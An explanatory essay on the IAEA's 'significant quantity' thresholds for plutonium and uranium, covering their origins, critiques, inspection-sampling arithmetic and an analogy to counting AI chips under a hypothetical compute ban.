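# The IAEA "significant quantity" as a measure of a nuclear weapon, and whether AI chips could be counted the same way

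## What a significant quantity is and what it is for

A significant quantity (SQ) is the amount of nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation whose inspectors visit civil nuclear plants to verify that states keep their commitments on nuclear material and facilities. The measures they use are called safeguards. The central commitments are in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party agrees not to make or acquire nuclear explosive devices (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards to verify that it complies (Article III).

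### Why inspectors need a number

The ban is on devices, but inspectors in a plant see material: fuel assemblies under water, drums of powder, cans in a vault. They would probably not find a device even in a state that was building one. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper on the system's legal vocabulary, thinks they would more likely find only indications of possible weapons work. An inspectorate that waited for a finished weapon would also be too late. So the IAEA tracks the material needed to make a weapon and checks whether all of it is still in peaceful use.

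Nuclear material is unusually well suited to being counted this way. The IAEA (1983) explained in a booklet for general readers that instruments can detect most nuclear materials easily and measure them accurately, which is not true of conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years the materials were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so there were few sources to watch.

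The IAEA's Board of Governors settled the contents of a model safeguards agreement for NPT parties, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for purposes unknown. Carlson points out that because the definition includes "purposes unknown", the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a weapon, which it could hardly ever do.

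The drafters gave no figures for "timely" or "significant". In 1983 the IAEA listed four things it had to express in numbers before it could plan inspections or judge its own performance: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. It added that the choice of these numbers depends on policy as well as physics.

An invented example shows what the first of the four does. Suppose a vault holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator may have replaced some of them with dummies. An inspector can recognise a dummy by measuring it but has no time to measure all 100 cans. If 8 kg is the amount that matters, an operator who took that much must have replaced at least four cans, and an inspector who measures 16 cans picked at random has about an even chance of finding a dummy. If the amount is 4 kg, the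 operator needs only two dummies, and the same chance takes 30 measurements. If it is 2 kg, one dummy is enough, and the same chance takes 50. Until someone fixes the amount, the inspector cannot work out how many measurements, short of all 100, are sufficient. The IAEA described much the same procedure for reactor fuel. When inspectors check a sample of the assemblies, their target is the number of assemblies that together contain one SQ.

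### The definition and the values

The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the SQ as the "approximate amount of nuclear material" for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ..." cannot be excluded. The amount allows for unavoidable losses when the material is converted and shaped.

Taken literally, the definition fits 80 kg of plutonium as well as 8 kg, since nobody can exclude the possibility of making a device with either amount. The SQ only makes sense as the low end of the range, where the possibility becomes serious. That point depends on how skilled and how wasteful the maker is assumed to be. The glossary entry doesn't specify the maker's skill, and this omission is probably the source of much of the confusion about the SQ.

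Understanding the table of values requires a little nuclear physics. Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. An isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split its atoms. Examples are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment means both the share of a particular isotope in an element and the industrial process that raises that share. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20% uranium-235, and low enriched uranium (LEU) is enriched uranium that contains less than 20%. Depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

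The glossary classes plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU as direct-use material, which a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Indirect-use material needs one of those two steps first. The state would have to enrich LEU or natural uranium, or irradiate uranium or thorium in a reactor, which turns uranium-238 into plutonium-239 and thorium into uranium-233. This is why thorium has an SQ even though natural thorium contains no fissile isotope. Direct-use material also includes the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, even though it takes more time and effort to turn into weapon components than plutonium free of fission products.

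| Class | Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use | Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Direct-use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct-use | HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect-use | Uranium below 20% uranium-235 (low enriched, natural and depleted) | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
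| Indirect-use | Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

For enriched uranium, the SQ is the weight of the uranium-235, not the total weight of the uranium. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium, and at 20% it is contained in 125 kg. Below 20%, the SQ rises to 75 kg of uranium-235. Just under that threshold, one SQ is therefore about 375 kg of uranium, three times as much as at 20%, although the material is almost the same. At 5%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, one SQ is 1,500 kg of uranium. For plutonium, all isotopes count towards the 8 kg, as long as plutonium-238 makes up less than 80%.

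The gap between the two classes fits paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153, which asks the IAEA to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle from which a state could readily make weapons, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. Another, practical argument for the gap is that someone who diverts LEU still has to run it through a reactor or an enrichment plant before it can be used in a weapon, and the IAEA counted those steps as further opportunities to detect the diversion.

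The IAEA can also use the table to add up different materials. A few tonnes of plutonium would be a negligible share of a total weight that included natural uranium. Counting in SQs gives the plutonium far more weight, because one tonne of it makes 125 SQs and one tonne of natural uranium makes a tenth of one. The IAEA (2020) used this unit in its account of safeguards in 2019. It reported that it had drawn up individual inspection approaches for 131 states, and that these states held 97% "by significant quantity" of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements.

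### Critical mass and the skilled designer

The critical mass is one of two amounts often confused with the SQ. It is the smallest amount of a fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement, and it changes with the material's purity, density, shape and surroundings. The IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing it with the SQ. In the 1983 booklet, the IAEA described the minimum critical mass for an explosive chain reaction as smaller than the "threshold amounts" behind the SQs. Those threshold amounts include process losses, and the IAEA traced them to a 1967 United Nations report.

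The other is the least material that a skilled designer could manage with, which depends on the designer. In a footnote to the same booklet, the IAEA acknowledged that the sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce both the critical mass and the threshold amount. It set those techniques aside as special cases, so the SQ is not an estimate of what the best weapon laboratories need.

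Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to two common descriptions of the SQ. One is that it is the minimum amount of material needed for a device. The other, which he found in an article by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is that it is roughly the material for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb. He is clearly right about the first. The second is a smaller fault, since the glossary definition is itself approximate, but it loses the caution in the definition's wording. "One cannot exclude a device" is a weaker claim than "one could build a device", and an inspectorate that wants to err on the safe side has reason to prefer the weaker claim.

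The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's, and Moore attributes the difference to the assumptions made about the adversary. The figure also depends on the purpose of the system. The IAEA is looking for a government that wants a nuclear explosive, whereas a national authority guarding plutonium against theft or terrorism may have to treat a much smaller amount as significant, for instance because plutonium is toxic.

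### Amounts below one SQ

A state breaks its safeguards agreement whether it diverts 1 kg of plutonium to a weapons programme or 8 kg. The first two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 require it to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, which includes every material in the table. Carlson defines diversion by the purpose for which a state uses the material, and his definition specifies no quantity. He also wants the term to cover material that a state should have declared but did not, since otherwise a state could escape the ban by not declaring it. The 2022 glossary also uses the term this way. The SQ values appear in the glossary, which has no legal status, as the IAEA states in the foreword.

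INFCIRC/153 contains some quantity limits with legal force, which are separate from the SQs. Under paragraph 37, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium weighted by enrichment) and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The natural uranium limit happens to equal one SQ, while 1 kg of plutonium is an eighth of one. An exemption frees the material from routine inspection but does not permit the state to use it in a weapon.

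The loss that inspectors aim to detect can be smaller or larger than one SQ. At a typical research reactor, they count the fuel assemblies and aim to detect the absence of a single one, which the IAEA said normally contained no more than 400 g of HEU. At some large plants handling LEU in bulk, measurement was too imprecise for a goal of one SQ, and in a few cases the IAEA had to set the goal as high as five. It therefore described its detection goals as guidelines, not "rigid requirements", and noted that inspectors may still detect a diversion smaller than the goal, but with a lower probability.

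The SQ determines how much inspection work is needed. In the glossary's terms, the inspection goal for a facility has two components. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over the accounting period. The timeliness component requires periodic checks for the abrupt loss of one SQ, at intervals that depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. A smaller SQ therefore requires more inspection and more money. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved the plutonium figure to 4 kg, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent, and he regards any change as politically charged for that reason. His estimate is rough, but an increase of about that size in the total effort is plausible. In the vault example, halving the amount nearly doubled the measurements at each visit, though that example did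 not cover how often inspectors should visit.

The IAEA used the SQ when it pressed Iran to let safeguards activities restart after the 2025 military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA (2026), it reminded Iran at the end of July 2025 that its goal is to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within one month, and that verification of Iran's declared HEU was therefore overdue. The IAEA based this conclusion on the time elapsed and its planning figures, not on a finding that any uranium was missing.

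When the IAEA judges a state's conduct, quantity is one piece of evidence among others. Where a state has failed to declare material, Carlson would have the IAEA consider the material's quantity and quality, and how it might fit into a route to a weapon. Quantity thresholds alone could not have settled the cases of South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005–8), whose failures the Board of Governors treated as very serious without finding non-compliance.

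### The same question for AI

If states agreed to prohibit a certain kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system, their inspectors would face a similar difficulty, because the system would not exist yet and they could see only the means of making it. Computing hardware is the easiest of those means to count. An AI chip is a processor designed to do the arithmetic of AI models, with many operations at once. Developers connect large numbers of these chips for a training run, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a body of data. This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip works. Since chips differ in speed, a mixed stock can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing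 rate. One H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a thousand running at full rate would perform nearly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a day. Is there a number of H100-equivalents, or of FLOP, at which inspectors could no longer rule out the possibility of building the prohibited system, as they can no longer rule out the possibility of building a nuclear device at 8 kg of plutonium?

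## Setting the amounts of plutonium and uranium

The IAEA took its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium from a United Nations report on the effects and costs of nuclear weapons. Ten years after that report, an advisory group recommended values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA still uses the group's SQ values. The documents show fairly clearly who chose the numbers and when, but the reasons are much harder to find.

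### The 1967 United Nations report

In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, to report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a state's security and economy. He appointed twelve experts, including the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission and the British government's chief scientific adviser. They served in their personal capacities and delivered a unanimous report in October 1967. The UN published it in 1968 as *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons*, and the IAEA cites it by its document number, A/6858.

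The amounts appear in the part on economics. To estimate the cost of a weapons programme, the experts needed an amount of material per warhead to multiply by a price per kilogram. They assumed that one warhead with a yield of about 20 kilotons, the explosive force of 20,000 tons of TNT, would take "some" 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium that was 95% plutonium-239. Ten plutonium warheads would take 80 kg, and the experts estimated that this plutonium would cost about $7 million a year for ten years.

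A cost estimate doesn't need as precise a figure for the material in a warhead as an inspection threshold does. The experts put the price of weapons-grade plutonium at $120,000 to $900,000 a kilogram, depending on the size of the programme. They wanted to know which countries could afford nuclear weapons, and an error of a kilogram or two per warhead would hardly have changed the answer.

In an annex, the United Nations experts credited both amounts to a Swedish study made for the report. They gave the results without the calculation, so a reader of the report cannot check the 8 kg or the 25 kg. They also noted that military secrecy severely limited what anyone had published about assembling warheads. The study may have come from Sweden's national defence research institute, whose director, Martin Fehrm, was one of the twelve experts.

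Moore objected to Edwin Lyman's description of the SQ as roughly the material for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb. The UN experts put the yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs at nearly 20 kilotons, about the same as the yield of the warhead whose cost they estimated. Lyman's description is therefore a fair account of where the plutonium figure came from. It fits the IAEA's definition less well, because the definition specifies no yield and would still include a device with a much smaller explosion.

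The IAEA called these quantities "threshold amounts" in its 1983 booklet and then based the SQs on them, keeping the weights but changing the materials they applied to.

| Material | United Nations cost estimates | IAEA threshold amount | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg, 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg, more than 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg of any plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 |
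| Enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium, 90–95% uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium, more than 90–95% uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more |
| Uranium-233 | No amount | 8 kg | 8 kg |

For enriched uranium, the unit changed from the weight of the uranium to the weight of the uranium-235 in it. The UN's 25 kg of uranium contained between 22.5 and 23.75 kg of uranium-235, so the SQ of 25 kg of uranium-235 is 5 to 11% larger than the original estimate. The difference is minor, since that estimate was only "some 25 kg".

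The IAEA cited A/6858 for all three threshold amounts, including the one for uranium-233. But the UN experts had left uranium-233 out of their costings because it was rare and, as far as they knew, nobody had used it in a weapon. In the booklet, the IAEA did not explain its figure for uranium-233. It may have used the same value as for plutonium.

### The advisory group and the 1977 values

INFCIRC/153 did not give a figure for "significant quantities". A speaker in a transcript published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said the drafters had left such technical points open because so many nations were involved. The IAEA assigned the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a body of technical experts, to fill them in.

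According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), SAGSI spent several years on the problem. Thomas Cochran worked on nuclear weapons at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, and was a long-standing critic of the SQ values. He writes that SAGSI found four terms, stated or implied in the treaty language, that needed numbers, and these became the four parameters that the IAEA listed in 1983. In 1977 SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

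Cochran was writing almost thirty years later, but other sources support his main points. The NRC noted in a paper on the events of 1977 that the IAEA had adopted provisional values. The IAEA wrote that it presented the goals to its Board of Governors in its safeguards report for that year and would use them until it developed better ones.

National policy could enter SAGSI's advice through the guidance governments gave their experts. According to an NRC memo, officials from four US agencies drafted principles and criteria to advise Carl Bennett, the American representative on the group. The US government also wanted to circulate its views on how to judge safeguards' effectiveness before a SAGSI meeting on 28 September, but missed the date. The memo doesn't show that any government pushed for a particular number of kilograms.

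The IAEA acknowledged that policy played a part in the numbers, but did not explain in the booklet which policy considerations shaped the SQs. It cited practical limits, such as imprecise measurement, to explain why the goal at a particular plant might differ from one SQ, but kept the SQ itself at the estimated amount a weapon-maker would need. This division is sensible in principle, because difficulty in measuring the material at a plant does not change how much plutonium a bomb needs.

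Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, doubted that the IAEA had kept practical limits out of its SQ values. They wrote that the reasons given for retaining the values included a shortage of money for safeguards and the inability of some plants to meet even the existing standard. If they were right, practical limits helped keep the SQs unchanged, but that doesn't explain how SAGSI arrived at them in 1977. Neither Cochran nor the IAEA reports what alternatives SAGSI considered, or whether it checked the ten-year-old UN estimates against anything else.

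The IAEA put the values into its *Safeguards Glossary*, first published in 1980 and revised in 1987, 2001 and 2022. In 1990 a British member of parliament asked whether the energy secretary had agreed the criteria for significant quantities. A minister replied that the IAEA's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the definition in the 1987 glossary (Hansard, 1990). The values that Cochran and Paine listed in 1995 are the same as those in the 2022 edition, so the provisional guidelines had lasted 45 years by 2022.

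The wording of the definition has changed more than the numbers. In 1983 the SQ was the quantity of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear device could not be ruled out, "taking into account any conversion process involved". By 2005 the definition no longer included that phrase, and Cochran was quoting a version close to today's, in which SQs allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture.

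### Whose device, how skilled and how many

Estimates of the material needed for a bomb depend on who is building the bomb. Cochran and Paine cite Thomas Shea of the IAEA, who wrote in 1992 that the SQs concern a state without nuclear weapons that might be trying to get its first one. The IAEA thought a single SQ would have hardly any political or military meaning for a state that already has an arsenal.

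The IAEA also chose to set the threshold at one device, which fits a treaty that bans even one. The UN experts had instead asked what would make a state a nuclear power of any consequence. Their "modest but significant" armament had 100 plutonium warheads, as well as bombers and missiles to carry them. At 8 kg each, the warheads would need 800 kg of plutonium. If the IAEA had wanted to detect a militarily useful force, it could have defended a threshold a hundred times higher.

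The IAEA set aside the sophisticated techniques of the nuclear-weapon states, and so assumed a bomb-maker of modest skill. Cochran and Paine objected that safeguards also cover countries as advanced as Germany and Japan, and that American designers had known these techniques since the late 1940s and early 1950s. This was one of their reasons for demanding an eightfold cut in the SQs.

The modest level of skill fits poorly with the IAEA's other assumptions. When it estimates conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs and has tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. In its Safeguards Criteria, the standard inspection rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, it started from the premise that no state's ability to turn diverted material into weapon-usable form could be ruled out. A state could be this well prepared and still need as much material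 as a beginner, because good preparation does not guarantee an efficient design. But the IAEA was less cautious in its assumption about quantity than in its assumption about time.

The IAEA uses the same SQ for every state, whatever the state's technical abilities. Since the early 2000s it has developed separate inspection approaches for individual states, and one of the six factors it now considers is the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities. These factors affect how often and how intensively inspectors work, but they don't change the SQ. When IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material, each route ends at one SQ in metallic form, whether the state is Japan or a country with a single research reactor.

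The figures also include an allowance for material lost in manufacture. The UN experts did not mention losses when they gave their two amounts, though "required for the production of" a warhead could well include them. The IAEA stated that the threshold amounts include losses but did not state how large the losses are, so its published definition does not show how much of the 8 kg is supposed to end up in the device. The allowance makes the SQ larger, which makes the inspectors' task easier. Cochran and Paine called the practice imprudent because a weapon-maker can recover a significant fraction of what is lost. Their point is reasonable, but recovery takes time, which a state trying to finish before the inspectors return might not have.

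Finally, an inspection goal of one SQ per plant works best if the state takes all its material from one plant. It could instead take slightly less than one SQ from each of many plants. The IAEA considered this in 1983 and judged it unattractive because so many operators and staff would have to cooperate. It added that preventing such a scheme would require a politically unacceptable level of inspection. Cochran and Paine concluded instead that the SQ should be considerably smaller than the amount needed for one weapon. The IAEA was probably right that a plot across dozens of sites would be hard to keep secret. Its argument is weaker for two or three sites, because far fewer people would have to know.

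### One value for almost all plutonium

The UN estimate was for plutonium with 95% plutonium-239, the kind a weapons programme would make for itself. Plutonium from fuel that has spent a long time in a power reactor has a larger share of other isotopes. The IAEA applies 8 kg to both, so inspectors do not have to work out a separate threshold for each batch, and a state cannot claim a larger allowance by arguing that its plutonium is of poor quality.

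The exception is plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, a specialised material used, for example, in generators that turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Under paragraph 36 of INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt this material from safeguards. The 80% threshold was in that model agreement seven years before SAGSI made its recommendations, and the SQ table follows it. The exception excludes very little plutonium. A batch with 75% plutonium-238 would be nothing like the material in the UN estimate, but 8 kg of it would still count as one SQ.

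### The step at 20% enrichment

For uranium, the IAEA did vary the amount with quality, but only in one step, the threefold jump at 20% enrichment. The effective kilogram, another safeguards unit, avoids such a jump by weighting uranium by its enrichment.

A larger amount for low enriched uranium makes some sense, because a state has to enrich it further and loses some uranium-235 in the waste stream, but those losses are too small to explain a factor of three. Cochran calculated that further enriching 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, which is one SQ if treated as low enriched, would produce 79–80 kg at 93.5%. That is about three SQs of HEU, and it contains almost all of the original uranium-235.

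Natural uranium gives a different result. One SQ is 10 tonnes, which contain about 70 kg of uranium-235. The United Nations experts assumed that an enrichment plant would recover 4.5 grams from each kilogram, so 10 tonnes would yield 45 kg, or 1.8 SQs of HEU. By the IAEA's own measure, the same 75 kg threshold therefore corresponds to nearly two devices' worth of material for natural uranium and three at the other end of the class.

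The 20-tonne value for depleted uranium does not seem to come from the 75 kg of uranium-235. Waste from American enrichment plants of the 1960s contained about 0.25% uranium-235, so 20 tonnes of it would hold only about 50 kg. A state would have more reason to irradiate depleted uranium to make plutonium than to enrich it, and the 20-tonne value may reflect that.

The IAEA did not derive the 75 kg figure or the 20% line in its 1983 booklet. It remarked only that 75 kg is roughly the uranium-235 in 10 tonnes of natural uranium, so SAGSI may have started from a round number of tonnes and applied the result to all uranium below 20%, though this is a guess. Cochran and Paine report that American regulations on the protection of nuclear material also single out uranium at 20% or more. The IAEA argued that low enriched uranium leaves inspectors further chances to detect a diversion, which is a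 good reason to set a larger amount for it than for highly enriched uranium. But this argument would support a factor of two or four as well as a factor of three, and it is weakest just below the 20% line, where most of the enrichment work is already done.

### Neptunium and americium

Neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel, have no SQ. They fall outside the legal definition of nuclear material used in safeguards agreements. But the IAEA's Board of Governors received papers on their "proliferation potential" in 1998 and 1999, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a separate scheme for monitoring them.

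The scheme addresses the risk that a state could separate neptunium or americium from other material and build up a stock. It applies to plants that hold material containing either element and have, or could have, the means to separate it. At these plants, inspectors carry out what the IAEA calls flowsheet verification, which means confirming directly that the plant is running the process the state declared. They can do this without an agreed figure for how much neptunium or americium a device would need, but they have to know a good deal about how each plant works.

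## Judging whether the amounts are too high

Critics have argued for decades that the SQs for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are larger than the amounts a state would need for its first nuclear device. In the best-known challenge, in August 1994, Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut both values to about an eighth of their size. The IAEA kept them, at least as much because of the cost of inspections as because of the amount of material a weapon needs.

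### The call for an eightfold cut

On 18 August 1994, Cochran and Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General. They wanted the SQ lowered from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kg to 3 kg for uranium-235 in HEU. They published their report four days later and revised it in April 1995.

German authorities had just seized nuclear material that smugglers had apparently brought from Russia. In one seizure that August, they found 350 grams of plutonium oxide. That is less than a twentieth of the IAEA's SQ but about a third of the value Cochran and Paine proposed, so the smuggling looked much more alarming when measured against their value.

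Their best argument is based on the IAEA's own definition, which sets no minimum size for the explosion. They pointed out that an explosion much weaker than the one at Nagasaki takes less material and would still devastate a city centre. This argument is hard to rebut if the threshold is supposed to cover any nuclear device.

They also argued that safeguards should assume a state has access to advanced technology, because the key information had since appeared in the unclassified literature. This argument is weaker, because a state may read about a technique without being able to make it work. A government building its first device might prefer to use more material to reduce the risk of failure. The proposed value of 1 kg depends heavily on the assumption about skill, while a smaller reduction does not.

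According to a *New York Times* article that Cochran and Paine reprinted, the proposal was based on Cochran's own calculations, government documents and conversations with anonymous weapons experts. Outsiders could therefore check only part of it. The Swedish study behind the 8 kg and 25 kg figures had the same problem.

Most of the other specialists agreed that the amounts should be lowered, but not on how far. Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing government adviser, told the newspaper that the plutonium value should come down to 4 kg or perhaps somewhat lower. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did not choose between 4, 2 and 1 kg, but thought a reduction probably made sense if it was affordable. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos for over twenty years, disagreed vehemently. He accepted that sophisticated designers could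 build a weapon with less, but doubted that terrorists could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His doubt about terrorists does little to justify the IAEA's values, since its safeguards are aimed at governments.

### The IAEA's reply

The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded almost at once to *The Wall Street Journal* that the IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said the member states set the benchmarks and preferred the higher figures partly because lower ones would make inspections substantially more expensive. At the time, the IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd thought that cost could easily double.

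Bruno Pellaud, the Deputy Director General in charge of safeguards, gave a more guarded formal answer on 13 September. He agreed that the values went back to analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the IAEA had reviewed them repeatedly, considering the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had each time found too little reason to change them. He added that the IAEA was studying its planning figures again as part of a larger programme to strengthen safeguards. Proposals were due in March 1995, but the SQs did not change.

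Pellaud's letter lists cost among the factors the IAEA considered, which largely confirms the suspicion that practical limits helped keep the values where they were. The glossary definition does not mention cost, so its readers would take 8 kg for an estimate about weapons, though it was partly a budget decision.

The IAEA could have kept the SQ separate from its detection goal, as it already did at some large plants, where the goal was several SQs. It could have lowered the plutonium SQ to 4 kg and planned most inspections around two SQs. The inspectors' work would have stayed the same, but everyone could have seen how far the goal exceeded the amount that mattered. Member states may not have wanted that gap to be visible.

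### The lower American figures

In an unclassified extract from a classification bulletin of February 1994, the US Department of Energy (DOE) declared that 4 kg of plutonium is enough to make a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, cites this statement as all but confirming that the IAEA's thresholds were too high, even for a state's first device. The study cautions that the SQ includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. It also notes that the DOE had made no such statement about uranium-235, so there is less official evidence that the 25 kg value is too high.

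The 4 kg figure comes from a statement that American weapons experts were first allowed to make in public in 1994. It shows that 4 kg is enough for a weapon, at least for an experienced weapons programme, but not whether a smaller amount would also be enough. Moore calls the figure the "DOE SQ", which makes it sound like a planning figure like the IAEA's.

American rules for guarding material against theft use even lower amounts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its strictest rules from a total of 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, counting each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. Plutonium alone therefore reaches that level at 2 kg. The DOE's strictest category also began at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 for metal and other easily converted forms, but at 6 kg of plutonium or 20 kg of uranium-235 for high-grade oxides and solutions.

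| Figure (as of 1994–95) | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Planning inspections of states |
| DOE unclassified statement | 4 kg | None | Saying publicly what is enough for a weapon |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest rules | 2 kg | 5 kg | Protection against theft |
| DOE, strictest rules, metal and similar forms | 2 kg | 5 kg | Protection against theft |
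| DOE, strictest rules, high-grade compounds | 6 kg | 20 kg | Protection against theft |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | Replacing the IAEA values |

The theft thresholds are poor evidence that the SQ is too high. A guard force has good reason to protect half a weapon's worth of plutonium, because a thief could steal the other half somewhere else. The DOE also set higher thresholds for compounds, because they need more processing, and these come close to the IAEA's values. The IAEA uses 8 kg for both metal and oxide, and accounts for the processing in its estimate of how long a state would need to convert the material.

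### Reasons to keep a figure that is too high

Even if 8 kg is more than a weapon requires, it may be good enough for planning inspections. Pellaud argued that there is some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, and that this chance rises gradually with the amount. In the vault of 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, an inspector has to measure 44 cans to have a 90% chance of finding a dummy when 8 kg is missing. The same 44 measurements give a 69% chance if only 4 kg is missing, and a 44% chance if only one can is missing. A government that needed only 4 kg would still be taking a considerable risk of being caught.

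How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the inspection was. An inspection with 16 measurements has a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, but about a 30% chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg. Pellaud did not give the IAEA's chances of detecting the loss of amounts well below one SQ, and without those figures nobody can tell whether his point answers the criticism.

Another defence is that a common figure can be used without judging how good a particular state's designers are. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) accept much of the criticism and say that Cochran and Paine argued convincingly for lowering the SQ, at least in some contexts. They still find the SQ useful as a reference point that governments have agreed on. They note that a White House official could clear the IAEA's figure for release much more easily than an estimate from Z Division,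 Livermore's intelligence group.

Secrecy matters for the IAEA too. The nuclear-weapon states know best how little material a device needs, and they have kept the minimum secret. If they supplied a precise value and the IAEA published it, that would help anyone who wanted to build a bomb. An old, rounded figure from a cost estimate reveals almost nothing. This argument weakened in 1994, when the DOE published a figure of 4 kg, because the IAEA could then have adopted that figure without revealing anything new. Secrecy is still a good reason not to set the SQ at the true minimum.

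Keeping the amounts unchanged also has some value. The IAEA reports its workload in SQs, and the 1994 proposal would have raised the count for one tonne of plutonium from 125 SQs to 1,000. That is mostly a nuisance, since anyone can recalculate the old statistics. Renegotiating with governments would be harder. Moore notes that each facility's inspection frequency becomes part of the IAEA's agreement with the state concerned, so a new value that altered the frequency could mean negotiating with many governments at once.

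### What halving the plutonium value would cost

Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would make inspections about twice as frequent, but frequency is only one part of the total effort. The effort also depends on how much inspectors check on each visit and how many places they have to cover, and a smaller SQ does not affect all three equally.

Moore reasons that inspectors must come often enough to prevent anyone from diverting one SQ between visits. If a state removed plutonium at a steady rate, it would reach 4 kg in half the time it took to reach 8 kg, so the visits would have to be twice as frequent. But according to the glossary text that Cochran reproduced, the IAEA bases inspection frequency on its timeliness goals for abrupt diversion. Those goals are tied to conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into weapon components. A state that could remove 8 kg in one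 night could also remove 4 kg in one night, so halving the SQ would not by itself change the interval between inspections.

It could do so indirectly. Cochran pointed out that substantially lower SQs might significantly affect the conversion times, though he did not estimate by how much. Half the material would probably take more than half the time to convert, since it has to go through the same steps.

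The amount of checking on each visit is more sensitive to the SQ. In the vault, halving the SQ nearly doubled the measurements needed for an even chance of detection, and for a 90% chance it raises them from 44 to 69. There is a simple rule behind these figures. Suppose there are *N* cans and the state must replace *r* of them to obtain one SQ. For a chance β of missing every dummy, the inspector needs roughly

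*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*r*</sup>)

measurements. If the SQ is halved, so is *r*, and the required number rises by a factor of 2 − *n*/*N*. An inspector who was checking only a few cans in every hundred has to check almost twice as many, while one who was already checking half of them needs only 1.5 times as many. Where each can holds 8 kg or more, nothing changes, because the state has to replace one can under either value. For counting items, then, doubling is the upper limit.

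The Office of Technology Assessment expected a lower SQ to lead to more frequent inspections at several small facilities in states that held less than one SQ under the existing definition. This is the clearest case in which a lower SQ would increase the frequency of inspections, but these facilities are a small part of the safeguards system.

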